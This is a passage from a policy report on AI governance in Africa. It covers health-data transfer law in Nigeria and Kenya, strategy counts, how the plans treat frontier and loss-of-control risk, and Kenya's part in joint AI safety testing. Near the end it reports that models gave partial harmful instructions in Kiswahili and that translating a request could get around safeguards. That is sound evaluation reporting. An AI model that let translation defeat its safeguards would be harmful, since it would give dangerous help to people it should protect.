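Data sovereignty is easier to judge when applied to a specific decision. Suppose the hospital mentioned earlier, which has scans but no chips, holds 100,000 chest X-rays with patient records. It wants to train a model to detect tuberculosis and plans to rent computing from a cloud company in Europe.

First, the hospital needs a legal ground for using the records. Both countries' data protection acts treat health data as sensitive. A patient who agreed to an X-ray has not necessarily agreed to its use in training a model, so the hospital needs specific consent or another legal ground, such as certain kinds of research. A research ethics committee would normally have to approve the project too.

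The hospital then prepares a data protection impact assessment, a written account of what could go wrong and how the hospital will prevent it. In Nigeria, if the assessment shows that the risk is still high after safeguards, the hospital must consult the Nigeria Data Protection Commission before processing begins. In Kenya, it must submit the assessment to the Data Commissioner 60 days before processing begins.

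The two countries' rules differ most on sending data abroad. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 allows a hospital to send patient records to a foreign cloud company if a law, contract or approved code binds the company to protect them adequately. The hospital judges whether the protection is adequate and records its reasons, and it does not ordinarily need a permit for each transfer. If the protection is inadequate, the hospital can rely on another ground, such as patients' informed consent to the transfer. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is stricter about sensitive data, because it requires both the patient's consent and confirmation of appropriate safeguards. Kenya's Data Commissioner can ask for proof and stop the transfer.

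For old records, Kenya's consent rule may be the hardest part to meet, because some of the patients will have moved or died. The hospital could remove names, dates and other identifying details, and if nobody could then link an image to a person, the data would fall outside both acts. But removing enough detail takes skill, because a rare condition combined with an age and a district can be enough to identify someone.

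Kenya already has a localisation rule for health care. Regulations from 2021 require organisations handling data for primary or secondary care to process it in Kenya or to keep at least one working copy there. Keeping a copy there costs little. A hospital with 100,000 X-rays of 10 megabytes each needs one terabyte of storage, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. It can keep that copy in Nairobi and, if it meets the other conditions, send another to Europe.

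Nigeria's act has no such general rule, but federal technology guidelines restrict storing government data abroad without approval, which could affect a public hospital. A Senate bill from February 2025 would go further and require companies to store Nigerian users' data in the country. If a local copy were enough, the cost to the hospital would again be small. If the records could not leave at all, the hospital would have to train on chips inside Nigeria, accepting the prices and waiting times of the few local suppliers, and might have to give up the project.

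Both acts restrict decisions made by software alone, so once the model is in use, a doctor should review its results before they determine anyone's treatment. Nigeria's directive would also require the hospital to keep monitoring the model and withdraw it if it became too risky.

### Local control against open flows

Supporters of localisation argue that control over data gives a country something to bargain with. The Nigerian storage bill would require foreign data companies to open a local office, and those earning more than 10 billion naira (about $7 million) in Nigeria would pay a levy. Nigeria has Africa's largest population, so a company might accept these terms to stay in the market, while Kenya has less leverage. Local storage also brings work to local data centres, and a Nigerian regulator can inspect a data centre in Lagos more easily than one in Dublin.

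The privacy argument for local storage is weaker than it looks. Equinix's data centre in Lagos would satisfy a rule that only requires data to be stored locally, but American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. Local handling also has risks. Amol and Wanzare's participants described relying on cyber café staff to complete government forms, which means giving personal details to strangers. Encryption with keys that the hospital holds, limits on access and a regulator able to enforce the law all protect patients better than local storage does.

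Letting data cross borders matters most where data and chips are scarce. Kenya scored 44 out of 100 for data availability in Oxford Insights' 2023 readiness index, and many of its government records are still on paper. Pooling X-rays with hospitals in Uganda and Tanzania would help a model work on images from other machines and other patients. Kenya's ministry recognises this and wants to harmonise data laws across East Africa. But its plan to tighten data residency rules conflicts with its aim of becoming a regional hub, because a hub in Nairobi needs other countries to let their data leave.

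Nigeria faces a similar tension. In November 2025 it ratified the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, which harmonises rules for cross-border digital trade. A strict data storage law could weaken the protocol, especially if other members copied it.

Requiring organizations to keep a local copy of important records, backed by strong contracts, would keep most of the benefits of control with far fewer drawbacks than a complete ban on data exports. A ban makes sense for a few datasets, such as military records, but it would leave hospitals unable to use the data it protected.

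Outside powers also shape these choices. In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, published by the think tank ECDPM in November 2026, Okolo, Abiero and Musoni argue that African governments pay too little attention to how far AI and data governance depend on each other. They trace the influence of US–China competition and of the "Brussels Effect", in which companies and governments outside the European Union adopt its rules to have access to its market. EU data and AI laws can also apply directly to organisations abroad.

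Nigeria's strategy lists 151 contributors, including 22 entries for people from Amazon, Google, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft. The list also includes Okolo and someone from Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Companies know things that ministries need to learn, but these companies would also gain or lose from rules on cloud services and data. Their presence on the list doesn't prove that they got what they wanted. Okolo and colleagues conclude that governments need to work on data infrastructure, capable institutions, regional coordination and accountability at the same time.

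### How many countries have a plan?

Kenya was the 16th African country with a national AI strategy, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The Standard repeated that ranking after November 2025. It remains the newest figure for the whole continent, but it reflects the count in March 2025, and the total has probably risen since.

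The African Union had counted only six stand-alone strategies in July 2024. Ten more governments are unlikely to have finished one in eight months, so the two counts must use different definitions. Some lists include drafts, roadmaps and broader digital plans, while others include only finished AI strategies. The count varies even within Kenya's own strategy, which cites a 2021 UNESCO survey in which 13 of 32 governments said they had launched AI strategies, names nine countries that have one, and then says that only three have plans the public can read.

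Buza and Taha's count is smaller but more recent, covering nine countries with information up to July 2026. Seven of the nine had adopted a strategy or policy: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda. Buza and Taha put Algeria's 2024 strategy at the drafting stage, although the African Union's list includes Algeria's 2021 strategy.

South Africa is the other exception. The country had drafted a national AI policy but had not adopted one by July 2026, more than a year after Kenya's ministry included South Africa among the countries with a strategy.

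## What the plans say about risks from the most advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, build these models, and people almost everywhere can use them. Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from frontier AI. It includes catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and loss of human control over systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It also includes an extreme concentration of power in the hands of whoever owns the best systems.

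What counts as large-scale depends on the size of the country. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion is about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual GDP but about 150% of Kenya's. The paper proposes keeping the threshold for deaths and grave injuries but setting the economic one at 5% of a country's GDP. That comes to $6.5 billion for Kenya, about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, and $180 billion for the United Kingdom. The companies' economic threshold therefore suits a large, rich country but would miss a disaster that bankrupted a small one.

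An ordinary banking fraud could cost $41 million, but Ireri and colleagues exclude most such cases by counting only sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI.

### The African Union's own list of risks

The Continental Strategy first lists environmental risks from AI's energy use, the fresh water used to cool data centres, and electronic waste. It then covers biased systems and the misuse of personal data, followed by job losses, wider gaps between men and women, unequal access to AI, and copyright. It lists disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge under "Risks to African Values". AI could already cause all of these harms in 2024, and governments have at least some experience of regulating most of them.

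The safety section is mostly about cybersecurity. It defines a system as safe and secure if unauthorised people can't get in, data doesn't leak, and staff find and contain any breach quickly. The same definition could apply to a bank's payment system. It doesn't cover the case that most worries frontier AI researchers, in which a model does something harmful without anyone having broken into it.

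The Continental Strategy takes its list of threats from a British government paper. The list covers online crime and abuse, fake media that weaken trust in politics, and physical danger as generative AI enters infrastructure and military systems. The paper was an annex to a longer discussion of frontier AI and looked ahead only to 2025, the year the Strategy's timetable began. The list therefore needed replacing almost as soon as governments started work, and the 2027 review is an obvious time to do it.

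The Continental AI Strategy comes closer to discussing frontier risk in its passage on military AI. It warns that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading one side to raise its threat level and the other to do the same. It also asks the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Existential risks are usually understood as threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The strategy gives no definition or example, but its wording allows the Commission to take up the subject without first asking ministers whether to put it on the agenda.

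The plans are vaguer about methods. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that they endorse transparent AI but give little detail on how to achieve it. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about technical measures, such as tools for detecting misinformation. They cite a September 2024 critique by the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, which asks in its title whether the strategy offers concrete safety proposals or "High-tech Hype".

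Some of the proposed institutions could deal with frontier risk if they had the staff and authority. According to Segun and colleagues, the African Union has appointed one of them, an expert group on AI's effects on peace, security and governance. Its remit is narrower than that of the general AI advisory board the union also promised.

The union also wanted a centre of excellence on AI safety and security and an annual conference on the subject. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues were still calling for a continental safety institute and a yearly forum, and wrote that Africa had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. By February 2026 there was an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, where several of Ireri's co-authors work. The hub could do much of the analysis the union wanted from its centre.

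The most ambitious proposal is an independent regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. But the companies that build frontier models are abroad and have no duty to apply. The board would have little to review unless governments made its approval a condition of something they control, such as public contracts. Segun and colleagues do not include the board among the union's safety measures.

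### What two surveys measured

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) tried to measure how much attention African governments pay to AI safety. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten states and the African Union, along with AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the union. They read every document in full and rated it by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied for automated text analysis. All fourteen strategies were rated high for their emphasis on development, but their safety ratings varied.

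| | Safety rating of strategy | Safety rating of speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Egypt | Low | Not covered |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

Iluobe and Selvan rated how prominent ethics, governance and risk management were in general, and nearly all of what they found concerned present-day problems such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's high rating therefore doesn't mean that it has a plan for a model that escapes control. Nigeria did well partly because its strategy includes a formal method for assessing risk, which could also be useful for frontier AI, but only if officials apply it to the risks frontier AI poses.

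The ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan report no test of whether other readers would have rated the documents the same way, and they left out Mauritius. Their text and tables also disagree in places. They describe South Africa as more focused on governance than most and Ethiopia as focused mainly on adoption, yet they rate Ethiopia's strategy higher on safety than South Africa's. The description fits the two countries' speeches better. Egypt's low rating is also surprising, because its second strategy calls for an AI law and regulator.

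African governments have written a fair amount about dependence on foreign companies and very little about loss of control over AI. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that the strategies seem to give no attention at all to long-term "structural" risks, including concentrated power, technological dependence and misaligned AI. That conclusion is too strong, because the African Union refers to existential risks and proposes to review large-scale systems, and Iluobe and Selvan themselves credit Kenya's strategy with addressing data colonialism and the power of technology platforms. Their statement elsewhere that these risks receive "little attention" fits the evidence better. Biological misuse has no clear place in the study's categories, so readers can learn little about it from the ratings.

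Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states assessed (11 of 41) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. A country counted if researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or work by a non-state group, so it could count even if its government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three.

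The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, before the Continental Strategy, Nigeria's and Kenya's strategies and the second edition of Egypt's, so the share would probably be higher now. The figure also covers reliability in general, so it doesn't measure how many governments had considered frontier risk.

Segun and colleagues made five proposals:

- a human rights approach to AI safety that protects the people most vulnerable to harm;
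- an African AI safety institute with access to advanced computing;
- public education about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

Some of what has been proposed already exists. AfroBench, a set of tests by the African research community Masakhane, covers 64 African languages. But it measures how well models perform, many of its tasks are adapted from English, and it doesn't monitor what is spreading online. The Cape Town hub and Kenya's work on joint testing, described below, are partial steps towards the proposed institute.

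### Should poor countries spend time on frontier risk?

The argument for leaving these risks to richer countries is that African countries have more urgent needs, starting with electricity. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu, who said Africa "should not even talk about AI" when people lack access to power. According to Ireri and colleagues, only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal coverage. A health minister who has to choose between nurses and specialists in catastrophic AI risk will rightly choose nurses.

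African governments also have little power over the laboratories that build frontier models. A regulator in Kigali can't inspect a training run in California, and a country that banned a frontier model might lose a useful product without making anybody safer. Iluobe and Selvan, who want governments to do more, accept that national parliaments can't manage these risks alone. They add that loss of control is harder to turn into a policy than deepfakes, which have identifiable victims and create political pressure.

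But the same shortages make African countries more vulnerable. An epidemic started with the help of AI could cross borders and would do the most damage where health workers are scarce. Citing *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), Segun and colleagues say more generally that AI risks may be more severe in Africa because of existing vulnerabilities and limited resources.

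Ireri and colleagues worry that companies will test AI in rich countries and assume that the results hold elsewhere. They compare this to the global campaign against malaria that began in 1955, which used much the same eradication strategy nearly everywhere. The strategy succeeded in many regions but failed in much of Africa, where weak health systems could not support it.

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Passing a test that assumes a stable connection, familiar diseases and a doctor who will catch mistakes is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a rural clinic with one nurse and regular power cuts.

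Ireri and colleagues do not think there is a specifically African way for AI to become misaligned, because developers in Lagos and London use the same training methods. But African languages and conditions may expose faults that went unnoticed elsewhere. African researchers therefore need to be able to run tests, but not a separate theory of loss of control.

Iluobe and Selvan argue that waiting is harmful because early choices about infrastructure, standards and suppliers are hard to reverse. This is convincing for cloud contracts, because switching suppliers is expensive. It is less convincing for loss of control over AI, since it's not obvious which options a country gives up by waiting a few years to study it.

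Waiting also leaves other people to set the rules. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western governments and companies dominate AI governance and often sideline poorer countries' priorities. *The Global South Can't Afford to Sit Out the AI Debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, rejects the idea that countries should wait until they are more digitally advanced. Attending more meetings won't give African states much influence if each asks for something different. The Continental Strategy sensibly proposes agreeing common positions before major events and using the African Union's seat in the G20.

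The electricity argument is a good reason not to build an expensive national programme on frontier AI, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because some precautions are cheap. Participants in a roundtable described in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* suggested adding safety benchmarks to procurement guidelines, avoiding dependence on a single supplier, and keeping alternatives that work without computers. Hospitals need such alternatives for power cuts anyway.

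Testing is affordable for some institutions too. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project using 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) could cost up to $6,000 a month. At the lowest price they quote, $10 per million output tokens, the same number of tokens would cost $500. Running the largest open models on local hardware costs much more, at $40,000 to $300,000 or more for second-hand equipment. Researchers can save money by screening with small models and keeping the expensive ones for difficult cases.

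### A broader meaning of safety

Some African researchers object to the way this debate defines safety. Segun and colleagues include social, economic and environmental harm in their definition. They point out that Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's count, and that outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. If AI takes over call centres and data entry, those countries could lose a route to development even if no model malfunctions. In the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), a participant in a discussion asks whose water will cool a data centre and whose job will disappear.

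This broader definition directs attention to harms that African voters can already see, and it gives labour and environment ministries a reason to take part. But it also allows a government to claim to take safety seriously while ignoring catastrophic misuse. A single score can easily hide that gap, as Iluobe and Selvan's high rating for Nigeria shows. Governments would do better to list the harms separately and name an official responsible for each.

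Language testing serves both agendas. Models tend to produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, according to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). In one international test, models answering in Kiswahili gave partial harmful instructions even while adding disclaimers. This is a problem for Kenyan users, and it could also help someone in another country get around a model's safeguards by translating a dangerous request.

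### Kenya's role in international testing

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models. In late 2025, the ten-member network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no African country had a dedicated safety institute, but Adan and colleagues count one in Kenya. They report that it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power.

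The network has published three joint exercises. In the second, in February 2025, Singapore ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenyan researchers labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers. Kenya did more in July 2025, when the network tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Kenyan researchers designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other country outside the lead group contributed any.

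Even then, the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were therefore among the people best placed to notice its errors, but they had little control over it. There is no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises either, so poverty doesn't fully explain this arrangement. The published reports don't show whether Kenya asked for a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

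Evaluators would need lasting resources as well as better access. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and rated only two as highly independent. Sunbird AI's project in Uganda had a grant for computing, and SAfriSenti in South Africa used university hardware and rented cloud services. Both tested how well AI handles African languages, a much smaller job than checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities. None of the twelve documented access to a company's model before release, so their findings came too late to influence the release decision.

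African concerns also reached the UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, where the UN's independent scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, the panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries because of existing vulnerabilities, weak infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. One of the panel's examples was a machine translation system that mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Such an error could kill a patient, and frontier safety tests would probably miss it because they seldom include the languages concerned.
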